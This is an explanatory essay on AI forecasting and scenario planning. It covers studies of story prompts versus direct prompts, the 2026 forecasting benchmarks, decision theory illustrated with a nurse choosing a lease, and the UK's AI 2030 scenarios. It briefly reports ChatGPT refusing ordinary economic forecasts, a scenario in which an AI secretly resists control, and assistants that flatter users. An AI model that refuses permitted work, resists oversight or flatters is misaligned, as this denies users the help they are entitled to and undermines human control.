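In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tried to get better forecasts from ChatGPT by asking it for fiction. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions whose training data ended in September 2021, so they could ask about events in 2022 and check the answers. They began with the Academy Awards. One prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television, ending with the presenter announcing the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

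| Award and winner | Asked directly | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

GPT-3.5 benefited less from stories. For supporting actor, its stories gave the award to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time and to Kotsur twice in 100 runs. For best actress, it mostly chose Kristen Stewart when asked directly and Olivia Colman in stories, neither of whom won. A scene that ends with an announcement forces the model to name a winner, but the name can still be wrong.

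A larger test with newer models found the reverse. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 334 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from the summer of 2024 and 130 more from that autumn. Every question came with summaries of recent news. The direct prompt asked for a probability. The story prompt asked for a short film script set the day after the question was due to be settled. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and what probability their models had given it. Each model answered five times, and Lu scored the median answer. The table gives ordinary Brier scores, not the doubled version.

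| Model | Summer: direct | Summer: story | Autumn: direct | Autumn: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
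| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

Eleven of the twelve models were more accurate when asked directly on the summer questions, and ten were on the autumn ones. The exceptions were both Qwen models, and the larger one's accuracy barely changed either way. On average, the script worsened scores by about 0.04 in the summer and 0.03 in the autumn. o3 was the best model on the summer questions, but its scripts were less accurate than GPT-4o's direct answers.

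Lu's result shows that the script made the forecasts less accurate, but a worse Brier score doesn't mean that the models overrated dramatic outcomes. The direction of the error varied; the two Claude models became underconfident in their scripts, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

### Why the two studies disagree

Refusals account for a good part of the difference between direct questions and stories. When Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4 directly about best actor, it declined to predict in almost half of the runs and named several people in another 26%. It picked a single nominee only 26 times, and 19 of those picks (73%) were Will Smith. That is much closer to the 97% in stories than the table's figure for direct questions is. For best actress, though, it picked one nominee in about 59 runs and was right in 13 (22%), so the 42% in stories is still a clear improvement.

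ChatGPT refused every time it was asked directly to forecast inflation and unemployment. It did supply monthly figures for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech. Without direct forecasts for comparison, the experiment can't show that the story made the figures more accurate, but it does show how much they depended on the scene. In a scene where an unnamed economist gave the figures to a class of students, the figures were mostly wrong. Powell's covered a wide range that usually included the true value. Telling GPT-4 that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true and relevant, made Powell's inflation figures less accurate.

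The models' training data may also have included some of the answers. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking ChatGPT about the 2022 college basketball tournament, winning lottery numbers and the top films of early 2022, and it failed each time. It was therefore probably not looking things up online, but its training data could still have included a few later articles about the Oscars. GPT-4 chose Ariana DeBose in 99 of 100 stories, although *West Side Story* did not reach cinemas until December 2021, three months after the cutoff. Rita Moreno's win of the same award for the same role in the 1961 film could explain this without any later articles. Five awards are too few to settle the matter, however many times the research assistants repeated the prompts.

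Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for Lu's result. For the summer questions, Lu gathered the news afterwards and filtered it by date, so a later edit to an old article could have revealed an answer. But for the autumn questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, and direct prompts still did better. Refusals hardly mattered either, since Lu mentions only that the two DeepSeek models refused to answer nine questions about China and Taiwan.

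Lu's prompts differed in much more than the story, which weakens the comparison. The direct prompt told the model to start from base rates, list the arguments on each side and aim for a good Brier score. The story prompt asked for a script of fewer than 150 words, said the experts' models were "NEVER wrong", and required a probability above 50% if the event had happened and below 50% if it had not. A model following those rules has to choose the ending first and then a probability to match. The scripts may have done worse because of these rules or the lack of advice about base rates, rather than because they were stories.

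The two studies suggest that a story can help when the model would otherwise refuse, but that a careful direct question works better when the model is willing to answer, as current assistants usually are. An assistant that needs a probability for one of its branches should therefore work it out before writing the scene, rather than take it from something a character says.

Neither study tested whether a model still estimates probability sensibly as a story grows. To test this, researchers could ask a model to write the nurse's two years in Bristol one event at a time and, after each addition, estimate how likely everything so far is. The estimate should fall, or at least never rise. They could then show the finished story to readers and ask how likely it seems. GPT-5's results on the election pairs make it plausible that a current model would pass the first part. Readers could still overestimate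 the story's likelihood if it never mentions the odds.

### How accurate models are now

Lu concluded that expert forecasters were still far ahead of the models, scoring 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352. But the experts' figure appears to be a median across questions, while o3's is an average, which a few bad misses can raise a lot. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. Since o3 answered more than twice as many, comparing the averages doesn't show who was better either.

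Results from 2026 are much clearer. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, in its contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 20 in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

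AI systems have also started to win open competitions. In the Metaculus Cup, which people and machines can both enter, an AI system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer edition by 20 August. That edition ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that no AI had won before. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), agrees with the other two. It reports on a test that sets AI systems against people with outstanding forecasting records.

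These results describe the best systems, and often several of them combined. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the combined forecast trailed the professionals by 12 points per question. When bots and professionals were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A graph in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) also showed that, as of May 2026, AI was approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but was still far from the professionals. Someone who types a question into a chat window gets one answer from one model, which may not have searched the news or worked through the base rates.

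The contests also use questions that get a clear answer within months, so forecasters and their developers can see their mistakes. An assistant that tells the nurse she has a 70% chance of being happy in Bristol after two years will probably never find out whether she was. Its record on elections and share prices is some reason to trust its general judgement, but it can't show whether the outcomes it gives a 70% chance in personal decisions happen about 70% of the time.

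## Should a scenario be chosen because it is likely or because it is useful?

Perhaps an assistant should leave probabilities out of its scenarios, since nobody can check its odds on most personal outcomes. Many scenario planners would advise this, and their view is much older than AI assistants. They want a scenario to be plausible, meaning that its events could happen and fit together, and they don't rank scenarios by probability. Forecasters think the probabilities are what the reader most needs to know.

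### Why planners leave out the odds

Herman Kahn had no past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds for his scenarios. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, explain that he wanted to give planners "ersatz experience", invented case histories to use where real ones were missing. Planners still distinguish risk, where past cases or a trusted model let someone calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where neither exists. They object that a percentage attached to an uncertain future looks like a measurement but may be only somebody's opinion. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, acknowledge that several of the six commentaries the journal *Foresight* ran on their 2020 article raised this objection.

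The record of long-range forecasting partly supports the planners. According to the CIA's *Limits of Prediction*, intelligence analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present, but even the most experienced might as well guess at random when they try to predict a break from the norm or a slow change over many years. Scoblic and Tetlock, who favour forecasting, concede that the best forecasters' answers look more and more like random guesses three to five years out.

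Accuracy fades faster on some topics than on others, though. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 and that nobody could fully check until 2022. It covered only slow-moving questions, such as whether a country's borders would change or whether it would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

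Planners also worry that a board that sees "60%" above one scenario may plan for that one and skim the others, including the one that should have worried it. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe a case that seems to support this concern. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three plausible futures. In one, the center worked as an "integrator", linking NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own. The integrator idea survived, however. The center later formed partnerships with industry, and SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts in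 2020.

If the team had kept only the futures that the leaders considered likely, it would have dropped the one that mattered most. But the leaders dismissed that future even though the team gave no odds, evidently because they judged it unlikely themselves.

### Why forecasters want them

Forecasters expect every reader to do what those leaders did. If the nurse gets three scenarios without odds, she may treat them as equally likely because they take up equal space on the page, or lean towards the one she can picture best. Tetlock's experts had far more training than she has, and their probability estimates still rose as they worked through scenarios about Canada. According to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, described policymaking in 1973 as making complicated bets about the future and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds".

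A planner who doesn't have to state odds can also pick convenient futures more easily. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most companies said little about how they built the scenarios or what they assumed, and the methods varied so much that a company could choose a flattering future without investors noticing. Not all planners agree that stories are enough. Another article in the same collection criticises scenarios for often lacking the numbers a manager needs for a concrete bid.

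Even a rough numerical probability can carry information that a word like "likely" loses. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the coarse categories that such words stand for, which made the forecasts less accurate. Tournament questions are usually short-term, so this is better evidence about forecasting next year's interest rates than about forecasting for a fifteen-year plan.

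Central banks have used both scenarios and probability distributions for decades. In December 2018, US Federal Reserve staff gave the rate-setting committee a chapter on risks that included a set of scenarios and a separate probability distribution for economic growth. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, point out that no formal method connected the two. One scenario described how a recession that began in the financial system might unfold, with no estimate of its likelihood. The distribution showed that the risk of a bad year had risen sharply, but committee members couldn't tell from it what had caused the increase. When Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, he found its probability charts hard to interpret and recommended more scenarios.

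Some of the disagreement comes from an unclear question: the probability of what? The exact story on the page, with all its details, has almost no chance of coming true, and a planner is right not to put a number on it. But the story usually stands for a family of similar futures, and the family can have a sizeable probability. Adrian and colleagues use this fact. They give each scenario a spread of outcomes around its central path, then look for weights that make the scenarios, mixed together, match a statistical forecast:

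statistical forecast ≈ w₁ × (scenario 1) + w₂ × (scenario 2) + …, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose the statistical forecast gives a 20% chance that the economy shrinks next year. The chance is 5% in the baseline scenario and 80% in the recession scenario. Giving the recession scenario a weight of 20% matches the forecast, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. If the forecast were 10%, the weight would drop to about 7%.

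The weights are therefore only as reliable as the forecast they are based on. When Adrian and colleagues re-examined December 2007, different statistical forecasts gave sharply different weights. The Federal Reserve's seven alternative scenarios included a credit crunch, but as a set they poorly covered the risk of a severe downturn. The New York Fed, whose staff talked to the big banks every day, put the chance of a shrinking economy at about 15%, while outside forecasters on average saw little danger. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, includes a measure of how far the best mixture of scenarios falls short of the statistical forecast. This check is useful because several well-written scenarios can all miss the same danger.

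### The climate scenario that people read as a forecast

Climate researchers have argued about this for twenty-five years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed probabilities to judge how serious the threat was, and would invent their own if scientists didn't provide them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what societies choose to do, so nobody can estimate their probability the way a physicist estimates the error in a measurement.

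Their reply is somewhat persuasive. How much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what people believe, but emissions depend partly on the policies that the scenarios are meant to inform. A government told that high emissions are 80% likely may act to prevent them, and its belief in the forecast would then have made the forecast wrong. Similarly, an assistant can reasonably estimate how things would go if the nurse signed the lease, but it would be odd to tell her how likely she is to sign it.

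A later set of scenarios included RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra warming influence it reaches by 2100. It was at the high end of the range and assumed a huge expansion of coal. Modellers had good reason to use it, because a large warming influence makes a climate model's response easy to tell apart from natural variation, and a bad case shows what might break. But many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", and readers took that to mean the future we would get unless governments acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the label was misleading, because such high emissions were becoming less likely every year. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario that same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to it.

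In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate modelling lowered the top of their emissions range. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that the old high emission levels "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump then posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to *On the death of RCP8.5* by Hausfather, Peters and Forster. A forecast can be wrong in that way, but RCP8.5, one of the old high-emissions scenarios, had no probability attached. Its label, "business as usual", had encouraged people to read it as a prediction.

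Calling a future "implausible" is also a judgement about probability. Anyone who rules out a future because renewables have become cheap is judging how likely it is, without saying whether the cut-off is 5% or one in a thousand. Planners who avoid probabilities make the same kind of judgement every time they leave a future out. A critic's newsletter, *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, told readers to reread the sentence containing the word "implausible", but that sentence doesn't give a cut-off.

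Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out the outcome people feared from it. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of climate-economy modellers, says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new, lower high-end scenario, because of uncertainties in the climate system. An assistant that decides one route to a bad result is far-fetched likewise needs to check whether the nurse could reach that result another way.

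### From scenarios to questions and back

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using both methods by leaving the long-range scenarios as stories and putting probabilities on their signposts. Their example starts with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. A set that includes rise, fall and everything in between gives a government little to act on, so they suggested a cluster of short-term questions for each future. For "Triumphant China", one question was whether China would control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020. Another was whether China's economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023.

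Each question has to be clear enough that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means, a requirement known as the clairvoyance test. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. In the nurse's case, "Will I be happy in Bristol?" could be replaced with "Will my partner have a transfer interview by 1 March?"

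A good signpost is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 70% chance that she settles in Bristol and a 30% chance that she goes back to Leeds within a year. She expects her partner to have an interview by 1 March in 60% of the futures where she settles and in 20% of those where she leaves. If the interview happens, her chance of settling rises to

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 ÷ 0.48, or about 88%

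If it doesn't, her chance falls to about 54%. An event equally likely in both futures, such as a wet February, would leave her chance at 70%.

By this standard, the question about growth above ten percent was precise but uninformative, which is an easy mistake to make when writing questions. A yes would have been striking, but few people expected one, so the no in 2023 was little evidence about whether China was on the way to triumph.

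RAND's forecasting programme used a related procedure, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* credits to the company Cultivate Labs. In 2026 Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published a fuller version called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps, which the hospital that is considering a new wing could follow like this:

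1. The board and the project's managers agree on the question, the period and who has a stake in the answer.
2. Subject experts help to write the scenarios, then break each one down. In one scenario, most surgery no longer needs an overnight bed. A driver of that future is faster recovery, and a signal of it is the share of hip patients who go home the same day. The team turns the signal into a question with a date: will more than 30% of the hospital's hip replacements in 2028 be day cases? It keeps the questions whose answers would matter most to the decision.
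3. The team arranges the questions on a map that shows which signal and driver each one belongs to.
4. Forecasters answer them, and the team feeds their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising result sends the team back to check its assumptions and the breakdown.
5. The team briefs the board on how the questions are trending, in time for the next planning round, and starts again.

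The method is exploratory, and its main appeal is that it uses each technique for what it does best. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise favours using forecasting to supplement scenario planning, not replace it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the programme behind the RAND work, has since closed, so others will have to find out whether organisations that follow the five steps make better decisions.

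It is harder to know in advance which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging the historical importance of current events. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) adds that journalists overlooked the 2012 paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking a varied set of questions to avoid relying too heavily on any single signpost.

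Cost used to limit the method to governments and large firms. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top forecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, and that AI systems can now do the job for ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge, such as how one party winning the election would change the odds of a stock market crash. Personal decisions depend on this kind of forecast. The nurse, for example, wants to know what will happen if she signs and if she doesn't.

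### When a scenario is useful

Scoblic and Tetlock warn that an event's probability is a poor guide to its significance. Decision theory gives a way to measure significance: a scenario is useful if considering it could change the choice.

Suppose the nurse can sign the two-year lease or rent a room by the month. There is a 90% chance that her new ward stays open, and a 10% chance that the hospital closes it within a year and she goes back to Leeds still owing rent. She scores each result in points that cover money and everything else she cares about.

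| | Ward stays open (90%) | Ward closes (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two-year lease | +100 | −500 | 40 |
| B: room by the month | +50 | +50 | 50 |

The average, which decision theorists call expected value, weights each result by its probability:

expected value of an option = sum over all states of (probability of the state × value of the option in that state)

The lease has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40. The room is worth 50 either way, so she should take the room, even though the lease would turn out better nine times in ten. An answer that described only the likely future would have led her to choose the lease, because it would have left out the unlikely loss that makes the room the better choice.

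The probability of closure still matters. If that probability is p, the lease averages 100 − 600p, which beats 50 only when p is below 1/12 (about 8.3%). It isn't enough for a planner to tell her that closure is plausible, because a 2% chance and a 20% chance are both plausible but call for opposite decisions.

The hospital may already know what it plans to do with the ward, and she could ask before Friday. There is a 90% chance she would hear that it is staying open, in which case she would sign and gain 100. Otherwise she would take the room and gain 50. Her average would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, compared with 50 if she had to choose without knowing. The answer is worth 45 points to her, and that is the most she should give up to get it. In general:

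value of information = (average result if she learns the state and then chooses) − (average result of the best option if she chooses now)

Real sources are less reliable. Suppose a manager would warn her about eight in ten closures, but would also wrongly warn her about one in ten of the wards that stay open. She would take the room after a warning and sign the lease otherwise. In 81% of cases she signs and gains 100, in 2% she signs and loses 500, and in 17% she takes the room and gains 50. That averages 79.5, so asking the manager is worth 29.5 points more than taking the room without asking. If she would take the room whatever the manager said, asking would be worth nothing for this decision. An assistant can use the same test to choose which question to ask her, or which fact to suggest she check.

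These formulas require a list of her options and the futures that could affect them. Scenario planners can fairly reply that making the list is the hard part, and that stories help with it. Reading about the closure might prompt her to ask the landlord for a break clause. Suppose a lease with the clause gains 90 if the ward stays open and loses 50 if it closes. At a 10% chance of closure, it averages 76, more than either original option. It beats the plain lease when the chance of closure is above about 2% and the room when the chance is below about 29%, so she no longer needs to know whether the true figure is 7% or 10%.

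### When nobody can give credible odds

When there are no comparable cases and sensible people can't agree even on a rough range, the nurse can compare the options' regrets. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option for that future.

| | Regret if ward stays open | Regret if ward closes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year lease | 0 | 550 | 550 |
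| Room by the month | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Lease with break clause | 10 | 100 | 100 |

A cautious chooser takes the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the room. This rule requires no probabilities, but it would also lead her to choose the room if the chance of closure were one in a million. If she can put the chance even roughly between 3% and 25%, she should prefer the break clause, which does better on average throughout that range. Comparing regrets is best kept for cases where she can't give even a rough range.

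For larger problems, RAND researchers developed robust decision making, which starts with a plan, whereas planners often start by agreeing on a most likely future and then find the best plan for it. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They work out what the cases where it fails have in common, change the plan to guard against those conditions, and test it again. The resulting scenarios describe the conditions under which the plan fails, so each one is relevant to the decision.

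Popper's *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022) applies this thinking to how a government makes security policy. Davis's *Lessons from RAND's work on planning under uncertainty for national security* (2012) recommends strategies that can cope with new aims, new circumstances and shocks, rather than strategies that are ideal for one expected future.

An assistant can do a small version of this in a chat. Suppose the flat costs £1,100 a month on the two-year lease, and a similar one costs £1,300 a month with no commitment. The lease saves her £200 for every month she stays, but if she leaves early, she owes rent until the landlord finds a new tenant. If that takes two months, she owes £2,200, so the lease costs more overall only if she leaves before 11 months. If it takes three months, she has to stay 16 and a half months to break even. If nobody takes over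 the flat, she has to stay a little over 20 months.

Without estimating any probabilities, the assistant has replaced "how will Bristol go?" with "might you leave within about a year?", which she is far better placed to answer. She still has to judge how likely she is to leave. Analysts who run thousands of cases also have to judge likelihood, because they choose which assumptions to vary and how widely. A plan that fails in 30% of the runs doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing, since some of the runs may describe very unlikely conditions.

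### Giving the odds and the reason separately

Adrian and colleagues observe that people often expect a single forecast to convey both what is most likely and what matters for the decision. An assistant can avoid this confusion by telling the user how likely each future is and why it is in the answer. It might write, "I'd put the chance that the ward closes within a year at about 10%. I'm including it because it's the one case where the lease would cost you far more than the room." For the likely future it might write, "I'd put the chance that the ward stays open at about 90%, so whatever you choose has to work in that case." If it has no basis for a number, it should say so and give the threshold at which the better option changes. In this example, the plain lease is a worse choice than the room if the chance of closure is more than about one in twelve.

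If the RCP8.5 climate scenario had carried a note saying that it was there to test the effects of very high emissions, and that its developers did not consider it the expected path, it would have been harder to label "business as usual."

A critic could object that a frightening scenario will dominate the answer however unlikely the assistant says it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee provide good evidence for this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so the odds made much less difference when the prospect was frightening. The payments were hypothetical, but a user who reads about being stranded in Bristol with a year's rent to pay may react similarly, and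 "about 10%" may not calm her down.

So an assistant also has to limit which frightening cases it includes and how much space it gives them. Many aren't useful. The nurse could fall seriously ill in Bristol, but if illness would hurt her equally under every option, it shouldn't influence her choice and the assistant should leave it out. The assistant should describe a useful case in a sentence or two, without dramatizing it, and suggest something she can do about it, such as phoning the hospital or asking for a break clause.

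Extremely unlikely disasters are harder to handle. A 0.1% chance of losing 50,000 points lowers an option's average by 50 points, as much as a 10% chance of losing 500. But an assistant's estimate of 0.1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that error may change which option is best. Before advising her against the move because of such a small estimated risk, the assistant should say how uncertain the estimate is and look for cheap protection, such as insurance or a limit on what she can lose.

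## Which futures should be set side by side?

A set of scenarios can mislead the user even if each one is useful. If the nurse asks what could happen in Bristol, an assistant might describe a best case, an expected case and a worst case. All three could be credible and still not show her what she would have to give up.

### The two usual sets

A planner builds the expected case by listing the things that could vary and choosing a middling value for each. Choosing the most favourable value for each gives the best case, and choosing the least favourable gives the worst. This works well when the user cares about one quantity. Someone renovating a kitchen can use "£9,000 if it goes smoothly, £12,000 most likely, £18,000 if the wiring has to be replaced", because she wants the cost to be low and needs to know whether she could pay the top figure.

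The other common set is a two-by-two grid. Planners choose two important uncertainties, give each one two possible outcomes, and combine them into four scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. The two uncertainties are whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether the Middle East stays at peace. A united cartel and a war lead to an oil embargo, while a divided cartel and peace lead to continued growth. The paper leaves the other two combinations unexplored because an analyst would probably learn less from them.

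A grid produces scenarios that differ in kind, not just in degree as growth rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would, but it can cover only two uncertainties. Polyscene, the program the paper describes, searches through chains of events instead. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which allows 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation in January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program produced eight scenarios. Five pairs were at war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that were actually at war by January 2026. The researchers built the model after those wars had begun, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

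### What the best case hides

A best case combines several separate outcomes. In the nurse's best case, she gets promoted, her savings grow and she has plenty of time with her partner. In her worst case, all three go wrong. If each has a 70% chance of going well, independently of the others, all three go well about 34% of the time and all three go badly about 3% of the time. In the other 63%, some go well and some go badly, which neither case describes.

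The expected case doesn't supply what is missing, because it tends to average the possibilities. A user may be heading for either an early promotion and a strained relationship, or a slow career and a close relationship. "Reasonable progress at work and a mostly happy home life" describes neither future.

In the best case Bristol beats Leeds on everything, and in the worst case it loses on everything, so the choice seems to depend only on how lucky she expects to be. A mixed-value branch shows her a trade-off that luck won't remove. For example, a staff shortage on her new ward would let her earn overtime and may make her a ward sister sooner, but it would also take up her evenings and weekends. A branch can also be good for one person and bad for another, as when her partner's transfer suits her but takes the partner away from a sick parent in Leeds.

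### How to build mixed branches

An assistant could follow these steps:

1. List the two to four things the user cares about, and ask if she hasn't said. The nurse cares about her savings, her career and time with her partner.
2. Look for uncertainties that help one of these and hurt another. Staffing on the ward does this. The price of the flat affects only her savings.
3. Include a success that costs something and a setback that opens something up. If her partner can't transfer, the couple will pay two rents, but they will keep the flat in Leeds and she could easily go back.
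4. Check that the branches exclude one another and cover the main possibilities. Yes-or-no questions with a date make this easy.
5. Say what each branch gives her and what it takes away, and leave her to decide how much each thing matters.

For the nurse, the two questions could be whether the ward has filled its vacancies by June and whether her partner has transferred by then.

| | Partner has transferred | Partner is still in Leeds |
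|---|---|---|
| Ward is short of staff | Overtime and an early promotion, but few evenings together | Overtime helps with the second rent and promotion comes early, but they see each other twice a month |
| Ward is fully staffed | Regular hours and evenings together, but slower promotion and no overtime | Time to study and to visit Leeds, but two rents use up her savings |

Each question has two possible answers, so exactly one of the four branches will happen. The choice of questions matters more than the grid. If the assistant had asked whether the rent would be low and whether the ward would stay open, one branch would have combined the two good answers and another the two bad ones, much like a best and a worst case.

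Whether a branch is better than staying in Leeds can depend on her priorities. Suppose she rates the top-left branch, compared with staying, as +4 for her career and −3 for time with her partner. If both matter equally, the total is +1 and she should prefer the branch. If time together matters twice as much, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and she should prefer to stay. The assistant can't look up the right weight, so when she wants a recommendation, it can give a conditional one: "If the promotion matters more to you than time with your partner, this branch is a reason to go."

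### Five futures for the British government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how professionals build a larger set. For the earlier version, the office and more than 70 experts identified five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version has six uncertainties because it separates how widely people use AI from how many jobs it replaces. This makes it easier to describe a future with heavy use of AI but without mass unemployment.

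| Scenario for 2030 | What goes well | What goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Job losses stay limited; cyber defences mostly keep up with attacks | AI adds little to growth; many young people depend on AI companions |
| Open Frontier | Many suppliers offer affordable AI; productivity rises | Cyberattacks are frequent; exposed sectors lay off staff |
| Augmented Growth | The economy booms; healthcare improves; unemployment is stable | Workers lose skills and struggle when systems fail |
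| Transformation Economy | Science and public services improve greatly | Unemployment reaches recession levels; profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Growth matches the post-war boom; decades of science take a few years | Unemployment is even higher; an AI system that secretly resists control runs critical systems |

All five scenarios mix benefits and risks, but Augmented Growth is close to a best case, and Take-Off is so dangerous that its benefits hardly count. Comparing Slow Burn with Open Frontier shows the clearest trade-off. AI is about equally capable in both, but in Open Frontier anyone can get powerful systems cheaply, so businesses and attackers both gain more. A minister has to decide how much security to give up for cheaper and more widely available AI. The scenarios don't include that judgement, but they come with questions for policymakers, such as "What gets easier, and what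 becomes harder?"

An assistant shouldn't copy two features of this set. The scenarios can overlap, and the office expects the real future to combine elements of all five. Overlap suits a workshop testing a policy, but nobody can give overlapping futures probabilities that add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against them. The earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says its futures are "all challenging" for this reason. But the nurse can respond to events, for example by refusing overtime, so the assistant should state what each branch assumes she does.

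### Why assistants may leave these branches out

None of the 2025 or 2026 studies described here counted how many of the futures an assistant wrote mixed good and bad outcomes. But the research shows that assistants tend to repeat the same ideas, side with the user, and write too cheerfully, all of which would make such futures rarer.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being practically identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

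These figures overstate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. In a test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

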